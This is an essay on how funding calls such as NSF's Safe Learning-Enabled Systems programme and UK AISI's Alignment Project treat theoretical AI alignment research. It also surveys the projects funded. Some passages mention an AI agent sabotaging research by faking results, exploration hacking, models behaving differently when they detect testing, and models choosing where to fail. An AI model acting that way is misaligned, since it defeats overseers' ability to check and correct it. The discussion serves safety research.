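# How government funding calls for AI alignment have treated theoretical research

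## What theoretical alignment research is and how funders choose projects

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human oversight as they become more capable. Most alignment research is experimental, meaning that researchers train or probe a model and report the results. A smaller part is theoretical. Its main product is a definition, theorem, proof or formal model, and experiments are secondary or absent. Since 2023, public bodies in the United States and Britain have funded alignment research through open competitions, and each has had to decide what to ask of theoretical researchers.

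*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) announced a $20 million programme from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic science. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body whose purpose, according to its *Our Research Agenda*, is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It runs the Alignment Project, which it describes as a global fund of over £27 million. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public agency for high-risk research, runs its own programme, Safeguarded AI, and also backs the Alignment Project. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, is NSF's partner in the American programme. It became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and its earlier grants carry the old name.

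### What the theorists work on

Three branches of mathematics and computer science come up repeatedly. Learning theory is the study of what a system will learn from given data and a given training procedure. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether a model that behaves well in training will still behave well in situations its training didn't cover. Computational complexity theory is the study of how much computation a problem takes. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* applies it to supervision, asking when a weaker overseer can check a stronger AI, when that is impossible, and how large the remaining error is. Game theory is the study of agents whose results depend on one another's choices. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* seeks incentives under which an AI system with its own aims would still do best by being honest.

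Some theorists are at an earlier stage and still lack the definitions they need. Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety work every year, has a web page called *Theory* that lists nine theoretical agendas, with four to ten papers under each. Researchers in "agent foundations" want mathematical accounts of concepts such as agency and optimisation. Those in the "learning-theoretic agenda" want a theory of intelligent agents, human and artificial, that is precise enough to define what it means for two agents to be aligned.

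That kind of work is easy to underrate. Complexity theorists have famous results on how a weak but trustworthy verifier can force a powerful, untrustworthy prover to tell the truth, but the theorems apply only once somebody has written the claim at issue in mathematics. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk to a UK AISI workshop, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wondered how anyone would do that for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and whether doing it might be 90% of the problem.

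### Why it is hard to judge in advance

Aaronson has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving to build a theory and alignment group at the University of Texas at Austin. After a few years in the field, he told the workshop that he still had no systematic answer to what theorists can do for alignment, but he had a collection of problems where theory had helped or plausibly could.

One of them is watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a language model's text so that anyone with the key can later detect it. Aaronson worked out how to do this without changing the quality of the text while he was on leave at OpenAI. OpenAI never deployed the scheme, partly because it feared that customers would dislike it and leave. Google DeepMind put a very similar one into its Gemini models. The mathematics was equally good at both companies, and no reviewer could have predicted from a proposal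 which of them would use the result.

Another example is further from any product. Take a neural network that turns 2*n* bits of input into *n* numbers, and count an input as bad if all *n* numbers are negative. With random weights, roughly one input in 2ⁿ should be bad, which makes about 2ⁿ bad inputs out of 2²ⁿ. A network with none would be an enormous coincidence. Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, a small theory non-profit, conjectured that such a coincidence always has a short certificate, something a checker could use to confirm with, say, 99% confidence that the network is of this special kind. If he is right, there is more hope of certifying from a network's weights what it will never do. Aaronson is sceptical. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, proved for which networks the question makes sense, but they have not settled the conjecture itself. They showed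 that for random networks exponentially wider than they are deep, the outputs on different inputs quickly become uncorrelated exactly when the function each neuron computes averages to zero over a bell curve.

A funder would usually score such a project using a *theory of change*, the chain of steps by which it is supposed to lead to the outcome the funder wants. Here, the theorem would make the question precise, someone would answer it, the answer would favour certification, someone would find a method fast enough for large trained networks, and developers would adopt it. The applicants control only the first step. Arb Research attaches a theory of change to many of the agendas in its review, often in a sentence or two, which is about as much detail as current knowledge supports. The funder can't rely on measurement instead. Coefficient Giving concedes that for some goals, such as reducing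 the risk of a bioterrorism catastrophe, formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is not very illuminating, and that it relies more on intermediate goals and on ranking grants by judgement. Alignment theory looks at least as hard to analyse this way.

Theoretical results can also rest on unrealistic assumptions. Dunbar and Aaronson study networks with random weights, whereas the networks people worry about have trained weights. In a 2025 post on its research agenda, UK AISI noted that learning theory can show when training gets close to the best possible result, but only for convex problems, roughly those whose error surface has a single valley. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. One of the main proofs about debate (a method in which AI systems argue over an answer and a weaker judge decides) relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time. The proof also assumes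 that everyone knows which steps of an argument are shaky, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. Such results can still be useful, because mathematicians often prove the idealised case first and weaken the assumptions later, but a reviewer has to guess which assumptions researchers will eventually manage to remove.

Funding only experiments would run into a version of the same problem. Aaronson fears that methods with only an empirical record will fail when it matters, against a system much smarter than the ones they worked on. Any model that a reputable company releases will have said the right things in testing, but it may have said them because it could tell that it was being tested. More tests of the same sort don't obviously help show whether it will act accordingly after release. UK AISI makes a related point that alignment methods may work unusually well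 on tasks that people can easily check, which would hide the ways in which those methods fail.

Experimental results can fail to carry over even between settings that use existing people and models. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) summarised the experiments on debate to that point. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but the gain had not generalised to set-ups where that difference was small or absent. A funder who rejects theory because its assumptions are unrealistic, and funds experiments on today's models instead, is still extrapolating, though less visibly.

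### Why a theorem is not a safety case

Engineers in older safety-critical industries bring different kinds of evidence together in a *safety case*: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for AI with a piece of theory at its centre, and it shows well how much a theorem leaves undone. They imagined a company using a slightly superhuman AI agent for its own AI research, with the danger that the agent sabotages the work, for instance by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate. To call it safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

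1. Training has brought the system close to equilibrium, the state in which both debaters play their best strategies.
2. Near equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During use, with training continuing, the error rate will not drift above some limit ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

A theorem about the debate game can establish the second claim, but only if the human judgements that feed into the game are reliable enough. The first claim is about what happened in an actual training run. A model might avoid trying certain strong strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues wrote that they did not yet know how to rule it out. Theory helps with the third claim, but the company must also keep training the system on the questions it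 meets in use.

The fourth claim depends mostly on the setting in which the agent is used. If, for illustration, ε is 1% and the agent gives 100,000 answers, the theorem allows 1,000 bad ones. Standard learning theory treats such failures as scattered at random, but UK AISI points out that the worst case is a capable model that chooses where to fail. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict their sketch to "low-stakes" uses. If ρ is the most harm that any single decision can do, and *k* is the delay before retraining corrects the system, then ρ*k* has to be small compared with everything at stake. In the sketch, the company keeps the agent in an offline data centre and resets it regularly. If one decision could lose everything, no delay is short enough, and the system can be unsafe even though the theorem is correct. Buhl and colleagues did not think that anyone could yet make a strong argument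 of this kind.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from established safety engineering, where it accompanies a system through its whole life. According to the paper, alignment researchers mostly write theirs after development, to justify deployment. If the critique is right, it probably helps theory a little, since a proof about a training method is most useful to people who have not yet chosen one.

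### What a funding call settles

A funding call, which NSF calls a solicitation, is a public invitation to apply for grants, with stated scope, rules and criteria. Much of how theory fares depends on a few of these terms, starting with scope. Under UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a project qualifies if it addresses one of two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Neither question favours a method, so a proof can qualify as readily as an experiment. NSF's scope was also broad, but every applicant had to include a plan for validation by simulation, prototype or trial on a real system. NSF also accepted proposals only from US universities and non-profit research organisations, so a theorist working alone could not apply.

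The effect of selection criteria depends on who applies them, because a complexity theorist and a robotics engineer can judge the "potential impact" of the same proposal very differently. Grant length and reporting requirements also matter. NSF offered at most three or four years, which is short for a hard open problem, and a researcher who has spent one of those years on a proof that failed has little to put in a progress report. Whoever makes the final decision may not be one of the experts who read the proposal.

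Public funders have limited freedom in how they choose projects. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notices of funding opportunities*, a US agency must publicly announce any grants it plans to award by open competition. The 2014 edition of the code already required agencies to publish their criteria and process and to run a merit review. Outside experts advise in such a review and officials decide, but which officials should decide has recently been disputed. In August 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025). Scientific American reported that peer review could continue under the order "provided that peer review recommendations remain advisory" to senior appointees. In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget released a draft rule for grants across the government, *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance*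 (2026). Vergano (2026), in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*, described the rule as giving those appointees the final decision on research grants. NSF planned to change its own process to match but has dropped the plan, at least for now, according to van Deelen (2026), in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*.

All this came after NSF had closed its safety programme to applications, so it cannot explain how the agency treated theory in 2023. But it does show how a government can interpret accountability for public money. The budget office wants every taxpayer dollar to be one that "either improves American lives or advances American interests". A theorist could argue that a proof about debate eventually does so, but the argument would take a long time to explain to an official who is not a specialist.

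A foundation doesn't have to make that argument. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* treats two $1 million grants as equally promising when one is certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it would consider work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. It does not require consensus among experts, because it thinks consensus filters out unusual ideas. Senior leaders formally approve grants but often defer to the staff member who knows the field. One grant went from proposal to approval in three days.

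Coefficient Giving sets its own limits on that freedom. It suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and it will not fund a project if it can't tell what success would look like. That test may be hard to meet for someone still looking for the right definition of "aligned". Some programmes also combine public and private money. The Alignment Project's backers include AI companies and philanthropies alongside government bodies, and when Open Philanthropy joined NSF's programme in 2023, applicants were judged on NSF's published review criteria.

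## What the NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call required of theory

NSF posted solicitation NSF 23-562 on 27 February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. It planned to spend $10 million in each of two budget years. A Foundation project could get up to $800,000 over at most three years, and a Synergy project could get between $800,001 and $1.5 million over at most four. NSF expected to fund up to five Foundation and four Synergy projects at each deadline. If all nine received the maximum, the Foundation projects would cost $4 million and the Synergy projects $6 million, using the whole year's budget. Synergy projects, which had the stricter rule about experiments, could therefore receive up to 60% of the money.

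NSF uses the term "learning-enabled system" for any system with machine-learning components. Most of its examples came from areas like medicine, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines, but it also included "foundational learning-based systems" that other people later apply to many tasks, a description that fits large language models. Its list of undesirable behaviours ranged from crashes and wrong predictions to "competently achieving unintended objectives". That last phrase is close to a definition of misalignment, so an alignment theorist could fit their work into the programme with little reframing.

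### Why NSF wanted more than tests

Developers usually evaluate a machine-learning system on a fixed test set of examples kept out of its training. NSF argued that this gives only limited assurance once the system meets conditions nobody has seen before. If a system makes no serious mistakes on 10,000 test inputs, its developers can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3 in 10,000. For a system that handles a million cases a day, that still allows up to about 300 serious mistakes a day. The bound also holds only if the daily cases come from the same source as the test cases, and in a hospital or on a road they often don't.

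NSF thought that proving a system safe on every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible" for learned components, so it proposed a less demanding standard. Researchers would often have to establish their guarantees on systematically generated data from environments that were realistic "yet appropriately pessimistic". They would also need better ways to monitor systems in use for unforeseen hazards. In some cases they might have to reverse-engineer a trained model to find behaviour that external testing would miss.

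Michael Littman, the director of one of the three NSF divisions behind the call, told Federal News Network that the aim was to apply safety principles from bridges and aeroplanes to software. Software that learns is harder to make safe in one respect. It keeps changing after release, so a theorem about the version engineers tested may not cover later versions. Littman wanted systems that would remain safe while they adapted to new data.

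Whatever the approach, NSF wanted a precise statement of the safety guarantee and rigorous evidence for it, "through analysis corroborated empirically and/or with mathematical proof". Read literally, the "and/or" means a proof alone could show that a system is safe, though it was not enough to get a grant.

### What every proposal had to contain

NSF asked for "general theories, principles, and methodologies" that go beyond specific problem instances. In the same sentence it wanted them to apply to state-of-the-art learning systems, with some thought given to scale and deployment. An ideal proposal would advance both the building of safe systems and the methods for reasoning about their safety. Applicants had 15 pages to describe all this, and had to include four sections with fixed titles, along with NSF's usual section on broader impacts:

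1. Components: the parts of the system, including the learned ones, and why they are appropriate.
2. Rationale: a plain-language account of what safety means for the system from end to end, stated either mathematically, with error bounds, or empirically. The applicant also had to explain why these safety properties are critical.
3. Safety Plan: the assumptions about the environment under which the system is safe, and an automated, semi-automated or interactive technique for establishing how far the system has the safety properties.
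4. Validation: a plan to show that the technique delivers the promised guarantees "through simulation, prototyping, and integration with actual (including sub-scale) learning-enabled systems".

NSF would return a proposal without review if it lacked any of the four, or if it was a Synergy proposal whose validation plan had no experiment on an actual learning-enabled system.

Read literally, the "and" in the validation rule requires every project to run simulations, build a prototype and work with a real system. The extra rule for Synergy projects would then add almost nothing. The more natural reading is that a Foundation project could use simulation alone. A theorist deciding whether to apply would have wanted to know which reading was correct, since simulating a toy system may take a student a few months, while building a prototype can occupy the whole project.

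NSF held a webinar on 5 April 2023, seven weeks before the first deadline, to answer questions about the call. *Webinar on NSF Proposal Solicitation* (Hunter, 2023) advertised it to computing researchers. NSF's public notice has no slides or answers attached, so any clarification about theory probably reached only the people who attended.

### What a purely theoretical proposal could do

A complexity theorist who wanted to prove a better theorem about debate could easily name the Components, which would be two debaters and perhaps a model acting as judge. For the Rationale, she could promise that the judge accepts a wrong answer in at most a fraction ε of cases, which would be precise enough for NSF.

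Applicants had some freedom in interpreting "end-to-end", a phrase that might worry a theorist whose bound covers a debate but not what happens when someone acts on the answer. Nikolai Matni, who led one of the winning Foundation projects, gave his interpretation to Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*. He said some people use the phrase for a guarantee on a full system rather than its individual components. His own team used it for the process of designing a system, deploying it, and applying lessons from deployment to the design.

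A theorist studying debate would get stuck on the Safety Plan. She could easily list her assumptions, because a theorem has to state them anyway, but she would struggle to supply a technique for establishing how far a given system has the safety property. A theorem of the form "if both debaters play their best strategies, the judge rarely errs" doesn't provide one. Somebody would have to measure how close real debaters come to their best strategies, and a debater that avoids certain strategies in training could make that measurement unreliable. She could propose a partial check, perhaps by training a new opponent to look for winning arguments that the original debater missed. That would be useful, but it would be a different project from proving the theorem.

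Validation would then take fairly few resources. As a Foundation applicant, she could have small models debate questions with known answers. Even the Synergy rule is easier for her to meet than it sounds, because an openly available language model is already an actual learning-enabled system, whereas a roboticist would need a robot.

Other kinds of theory fit the form less well. An impossibility theorem might show that no overseer with limited computing power can detect some class of failures. Developers would want to know that, but the theorem offers no safety technique to validate. Researchers in agent foundations often have no system whose components they could describe. Dunbar and Aaronson's work on certifying neural networks fits poorly because it studies networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. They could have said they would study trained networks later, and a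 generous reviewer might have accepted that.

A theorist in this position could look for an experimental partner, but NSF's limits on participation made good partners scarce. Each investigator could join only one proposal per deadline, even as a consultant, and hold at most two awards over the life of the programme.

Researchers could also apply to another part of NSF, and this later became easier. By June 2024, five months after the call's last deadline, NSF was presenting a separate programme to researchers. NSF's *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) invited work on the "most challenging mathematical and theoretical questions" about what AI methods can do, where their limits are and which properties emerge in them. The programme covered AI in general, so a proposal on oversight would presumably have had to compete with proposals on why deep learning works.

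Theory-led proposals could still win funding under the call. NSF's first awards included a Harvard project titled "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety".

### The case for demanding validation

The best reason for the rule is that a guarantee is only as good as its assumptions, and a proof can't check those. Suppose someone proves that a system fails on at most 1% of inputs drawn from a distribution *D*, while in use the inputs come from a somewhat different distribution *D*′. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two, meaning the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. All that the theorem now ensures is

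failure rate under *D*′ ≤ 1% + δ.

With δ at 10%, the guarantee weakens from 1% to 11%, although every step of the proof is still correct. Somebody has to collect data where the system will operate to find out how large δ is, because it can't be derived from the proof.

Some of the programme's own researchers later raised the same concern in *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop that Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organised in February 2025 for the grantees and other researchers. According to the report, probabilistic guarantees rely on assumptions about inputs that may not hold in practice, and the methods behind them are brittle when the inputs shift.

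Worst-case guarantees can have a similar weakness. Researchers often try to prove local robustness, which means that for a network *f* and an input *x*, *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within a distance *r* of *x*. Such a proof covers far more inputs than any test could. But the distance is usually a simple measure of how much the pixel values have changed, and changes to images on the road are more likely to come from rain or fog (the workshop's own examples). Fog can alter nearly every pixel by a large amount without changing the pedestrian's position. The theorem then doesn't apply to the foggy image, because it lies well outside the radius.

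A proof can also succeed because the specification requires too little of the system. For example, a car that never leaves the garage is certain to satisfy "never hit anyone." Workshop participants worried about a more realistic version of this problem, in which engineers exaggerate the worst case and get a system so cautious that it becomes less safe. A trial would probably reveal this quickly, but a proof would reveal it only if the specification also required the system to be useful.

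NSF had set a similar rule, also tied to the size of the grant, in *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, a 2021 call for research on machines that combine computing with physical parts. Projects above $500,000 had to include "validation of theory through empirical demonstration in a prototype or testbed", while smaller ones needed only a plan for evaluating their ideas. The safety call may have taken its rule from the older one. This is a guess, but it has some support, because David Corman was a programme officer on both calls. The rule makes sense for cyber-physical systems, because a researcher with a theorem about drones can buy a drone and fly it.

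The rule also followed from NSF's goal for the programme. NSF would consider the programme a success if developers could explain informally why their systems were safe to deploy, and could support that explanation with rigorous evidence that the systems met a precise specification. Even a deep theorem does little to help developers do this if nobody can connect it to a system.

This is less convincing for the failures that worry alignment researchers most. A simulation can show whether a walking robot slips on wet ground, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model is competently pursuing an unintended objective, because a capable model may recognise that it is in a simulation. For that kind of failure, a validation plan mostly produces more of the evidence that NSF had just called limited, though pessimistic scenarios would improve it somewhat. Some alignment theory is also about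 systems more capable than any that exist, and nobody can run a trial on those. NSF's rules made no allowance for such work. That was defensible with about nine grants a year and plenty of more immediate problems, but it favoured theory in areas where experiments were already informative.

### What was out of scope

NSF ruled out four kinds of proposal. Two of the exclusions simply required proposals to address safety. NSF would not fund work that applied existing machine-learning methods without attention to safety characteristics such as robustness or uncertainty, or work on learning-enabled systems that did not also focus on their safety. The other two exclusions could unexpectedly disqualify a theorist's proposal.

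The call excluded proposals that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. Learning theorists often prove bounds on average error, and a tighter bound of that kind would not have qualified on its own. For example, one controller might lose 1 unit on every run, while another loses nothing on 999 runs out of 1,000 and 1,000 units on the remaining one. Their average loss is the same, so a bound on the average does not distinguish them, although only the second ever has a catastrophe. A bound on the probability of a very large loss would be in scope, because it addresses what NSF called tail risk.

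Readers disagreed about how far this exclusion went. *USD20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a LessWrong forum post announcing the call, took it to cover all research with "high capabilities externalities", meaning large side benefits for people trying to make AI more powerful. A commenter replied that the wording excluded only work that makes a system safer by making it more competent on standard measures. The commenter seems to be right, so NSF could have funded a theory of how models work even if it later helped developers make models stronger more than it helped make them safe.

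The remaining exclusion was "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". NSF gave no reason in the solicitation. Littman told Federal News Network that NSF had set up other programmes for particular problems in AI and computer security, so it may just have wanted to avoid funding the same work twice.

The word "adversary" is ambiguous to theorists because so much of their mathematics includes one. A complexity theorist who studies oversight treats the AI as a prover that may be lying, and a worst-case bound is in effect a bound against an opponent who picks the input. NSF presumably meant human attackers. Matni told Mallon that his winning project could include adversarial training, in which the designer identifies the worst situation the system might meet and makes the system robust to it. So worst-case methods were acceptable when the purpose was safety in a difficult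 environment.

Grantees and their guests soon went beyond the boundary. At the 2025 workshop, one of the four working groups discussed attacks and defences, and *Science of Safe AI* lists safety with respect to adversaries as one of three broad types of safety.

### How NSF judged the proposals

NSF judges every proposal on two criteria, intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). A proposal must satisfy both. For each criterion, reviewers consider how original the idea is, whether the plan is sound and includes a way to assess success, how well qualified the applicants are, and whether they have adequate resources.

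The second criterion, broader impacts, is fairly lenient toward mathematicians. NSF counts better science teaching, public understanding of technology and wider participation in science among the benefits to society. A theorist could therefore offer a new course and a summer school without arguing that the theorem would make any AI system safer. NSF also acknowledges that evaluating the broader impacts of a small project in isolation is unlikely to be meaningful. It holds investigators accountable for carrying out the activities they described and documenting the outputs, so a mathematician who works on a conjecture for three years without settling it can still meet these obligations.

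The safety call added four criteria of its own, which repeat the required sections almost word for word. A proposal had to include Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation sections to be reviewed, and reviewers then judged it on the same four points. Running a summer school could not make up for a weak validation plan. Most of the pressure on theorists came from these added criteria rather than from NSF's general standards.

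NSF published no weights for the six criteria, so much depended on the reviewers. Programme officers choose them, usually three to ten outside experts for each proposal. The officer considers their advice and makes a recommendation, which a division director accepts or rejects. Four officers from three divisions were the contacts for the safety programme. A panel of control engineers might expect "validation" to mean tests on hardware or in a detailed simulator, while learning theorists might accept a few graphs at the end of a paper. According to *Science of Safe AI*, most of the grantees had backgrounds in control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, but that could reflect who applied as much as who reviewed the proposals.

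### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, which funded much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, was also a named partner. Under the terms, NSF ran the review and chose the projects without either funder's involvement. The funders' employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

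They could, however, observe the review and read the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews with the reviewers' names removed. NSF also agreed to share information from the grantees' annual and final reports. This may have been very useful to a foundation that wanted to know which American academics were interested in AI safety and what other academics thought of their ideas. But Open Philanthropy had given up its usual freedom to back a long shot on one staff member's judgement.

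Any influence Open Philanthropy had on the treatment of theory would have come while the call was being drafted. The LessWrong announcement mentions "a year of negotiation" and calls Open Philanthropy's support "essential to creating this opportunity". A copy of *USD20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, highlights the passages on monitoring and on reverse-engineering a model's internal logic. Those passages, like the phrase about unintended objectives, would fit in an alignment research agenda, but they could equally have come from Open Philanthropy or NSF's own staff.

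Open Philanthropy published very little about its reasons for the NSF grant. On its two-sentence grant page, it describes the recipients as basic research projects seeking a way to "guarantee" that machine-learning systems are safe, and places the grant in its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. It explained more about a grant of similar size seven years earlier, when it recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a new centre under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) explained that such a centre could help establish AI safety research as a field and make it easier for researchers to enter. The same motive could explain the NSF grant, since NSF also hoped to create a community of researchers, but the later page does not confirm this.

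These descriptions could give applicants quite different ideas of the programme. Open Philanthropy's "guarantee" suggests proofs, whereas the LessWrong post announced a request for proposals for "empirical AI safety research". NSF's text supports both readings, but applicants had to read as far as the required sections to learn that a guarantee needed a plan for validating it.

Most commenters on *USD20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* were pleased. One cited an estimate that global spending on AI safety in 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million, and concluded that the programme was roughly equal to a year of global funding. This slightly overstates the programme's relative size, because NSF was spreading the money over two years. Another thought that AI safety was becoming respectable among academics. A third asked why applicants needed to be in the United States. The commenters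 argued about capabilities but did not discuss the validation rule, perhaps because independent theorists, who had some of the best reasons to object to it, could not have applied anyway.

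## What the NSF programme funded and what followed

In late 2023 NSF announced the programme's first awards, $10.9 million for 11 projects. It had planned to spend $10 million a year on at most nine projects. NSF didn't say how many were Synergy projects, but there must have been at least three, because the grant limits would have capped the total at $10.2 million if there were only two.

NSF warned applicants about the limits of testing in its call, but its later announcement described systems "rigorously tested to ensure that unsafe behaviors will not arise when deployed", a guarantee that testing cannot provide.

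### What the 11 teams set out to make

The table below sorts the projects by main product, which gives a rough idea of how theory fared. "Formal" means the team mainly wanted a mathematical result, a formal language, or a way of checking a system against a precise specification. "Algorithm" means a new learner, controller or monitor, usually with some guarantee. "Experiment" means the tests themselves were the main product. The sorting is based on NSF's titles and its one- or two-sentence summaries, plus longer descriptions of the Nebraska project and of Penn's project with Berkeley.

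| Institutions | Project | Main product | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Theoretical assurances for generative AI | Formal | Generative AI |
| UCLA, Illinois | Verifying safety constraints on AI that generates sequences | Formal | Generative AI |
| Nebraska, Augusta | Yes-or-no and numerical safety assessment | Formal | Vehicles |
| Penn, Berkeley | Joining offline design to online adaptation | Algorithm | Robots |
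| Penn | Reinforcement learning guided by specifications | Algorithm | Robots |
| Princeton | A supervisor that intervenes when a robot is about to do something unsafe | Algorithm | Robots, cars |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected changes | Algorithm | Autonomous systems |
| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Safety when conditions shift | Algorithm | Power systems |
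| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Safe distributional reinforcement learning | Algorithm | General |
| Wisconsin | Detecting data unlike the training data | Algorithm | General |
| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software | Experiment | Vehicles |

That makes three formal projects, seven algorithm projects and one experiment. Two of the formal projects are borderline. The Harvard project was to produce "deployment methods" backed by theory, according to NSF's summary, and the UCLA team planned algorithms for assessing AI programs. Counting both as algorithm projects changes the totals to one, nine and one. The Michigan project is also hard to place, because its title ends "Theories, Algorithms, and Experiments", which covers all three categories.

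Seven projects concern robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines, two concern generative AI, and two are about machine learning in general. Harvard's title, which ends "Near and Long Term", is the only one that mentions the long term and the only one that describes a whole project as theoretical. The UCLA summary lists aligning AI with human values as one of several benefits the public might expect. Although the call's wording left room for alignment theory, NSF funded at most one or two projects in the first round that an alignment theorist would recognise as close to their own work.

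Award descriptions are weak evidence for some of this. Applicants write them to match the call, sometimes very closely. For example, CPS-VO, a website for cyber-physical systems researchers, reproduces the abstract of a 2024 award to Cornell and Georgia Tech under the title *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*. One sentence in the abstract, on the limits of fixed test sets, is NSF's own sentence with "high-stakes" changed to "complex". A "guarantee" in an abstract can also mean anything from a theorem to a good test score. The abstracts describe only winning proposals, so they can't be used to tell whether reviewers turned theorists down or few theorists applied.

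### The second round

NSF chose a second group of projects in 2024, but the evidence about them is less complete. CPS-VO has records of two, both running from October 2024 to September 2027. One is the Cornell and Georgia Tech award, and the other went to Tianyi Zhang at Purdue for testing and repairing the software of autonomous vehicles in near-collision traffic.

ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the agenda for the grantees' meeting in February 2025, lists 21 short talks by the programme's investigators. Ten of them match no project from 2023. Two of those ten are on the awards above, and the other eight probably come from the second round as well.

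Judging by titles alone, this group was somewhat closer to alignment. Daniel Brown of the University of Utah spoke on "high-confidence guarantees" for systems that learn what to value. Sandhya Saisubramanian of Oregon State University spoke on aligning an agent's norms with people's by refining its specification. Other talks covered robots that help older people live at home, groups of cooperating agents, and neural networks for graph data. No talk appears from its title to be about how a weaker overseer could supervise a stronger AI, the main question for theorists who work on debate.

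The Cornell and Georgia Tech project is an example of a fairly mathematical award in this round. Its investigators draw on control theory, multi-agent autonomy and formal methods. They study systems that learn an explicit model of their surroundings, systems that learn which actions work without such a model, and combinations of the two. Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025), in slides with the same title as the award, promise a learning method with "predefined time convergence guarantees", meaning that the system settles by a deadline the designer has chosen. This is a stronger guarantee than settling eventually, which matters for cars on a road. They planned to test the work with robotic cars in a scaled-down city and with people in a virtual-reality driving simulator.

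### Penn and Berkeley: a guarantee for the design process

Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, with Benjamin Recht of Berkeley, wanted to guarantee safety throughout a repeating cycle of design and use. The project's page at Penn's GRASP robotics laboratory, *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes two phases. In the offline phase, engineers build a system that is provably robust to "known unknowns", the problems they can foresee without knowing exactly what form they will take. In the online phase, the deployed system monitors for "unknown unknowns", which nobody foresaw, and adapts to them if it can. The engineers then use the data it recorded in the next design. The project aims at a mathematical guarantee for the whole cycle, but its page promises safety against unknown unknowns only "when possible".

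Much of the offline phase turns on how a designer should use an uncertain estimate. Matni, Pappas and Recht (2025), in slides under the same title as the project, present a result on this by Tesshu Fujinami, Bruce Lee, Matni and Pappas. An engineer has data from a machine whose behaviour depends on unknown numbers, estimates those numbers, and must then choose a controller. The slides compare three ways of choosing:

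- *Certainty equivalence* treats the estimate as the truth. It performs well when the estimate is good and is unreliable when data are scarce.
- *Robust control* takes every value the data allow and minimises the cost in the worst case. It is reliable with little data but overly cautious.
- *Domain randomisation* minimises the average cost over the values the data allow. Roboticists already use it when they train a robot in many varied simulations before letting it into the real world.

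A very small example makes the difference concrete. Let the machine's state be one number, *x*, which should stay near zero. At each step *x* becomes *ax* + *u* plus some noise, the controller sets *u* = −*kx*, and the cost is *x*² + *u*². A deviation is therefore multiplied by *a* − *k* at each step, and it dies away only if *a* − *k* lies between −1 and 1. Suppose that the estimate of *a* is 1.5 but the data allow anything from 0.8 to 2.2. The three methods then choose as follows:

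| Method | Chosen *k* | Long-run cost if *a* is 1.5 | Deviations if *a* is 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 1.09 | Lowest possible | Grow 11% per step |
| Domain randomisation | 1.37 | 11% above lowest | Shrink 17% per step |
| Robust control | 1.50 | 24% above lowest | Shrink 30% per step |

Certainty equivalence is best if the estimate is right, but the machine runs out of control if *a* turns out to be 2.2. Domain randomisation avoids that for about half the extra cost of robust control. Averaging protects against rare disasters here because the cost of an unstable machine grows without limit, so the average cost does too if even a small part of the range is unstable. If the cost were capped, averaging could accept a small chance of disaster in return for better ordinary performance.

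Fujinami and colleagues call domain randomisation "sample efficient", meaning it makes good use of limited data. Their paper covers linear quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the present state and the control, and the cost is quadratic. The noise in the slides is Gaussian, and the designer knows the form of the equations but not the numbers in them. These assumptions are standard in control theory and a reasonable place to start, but they leave out most of what makes a legged robot difficult to control. When a robot steps on oil, the equations themselves may change. If they do, the true machine is no longer among those the designer averaged over, and the result doesn't apply.

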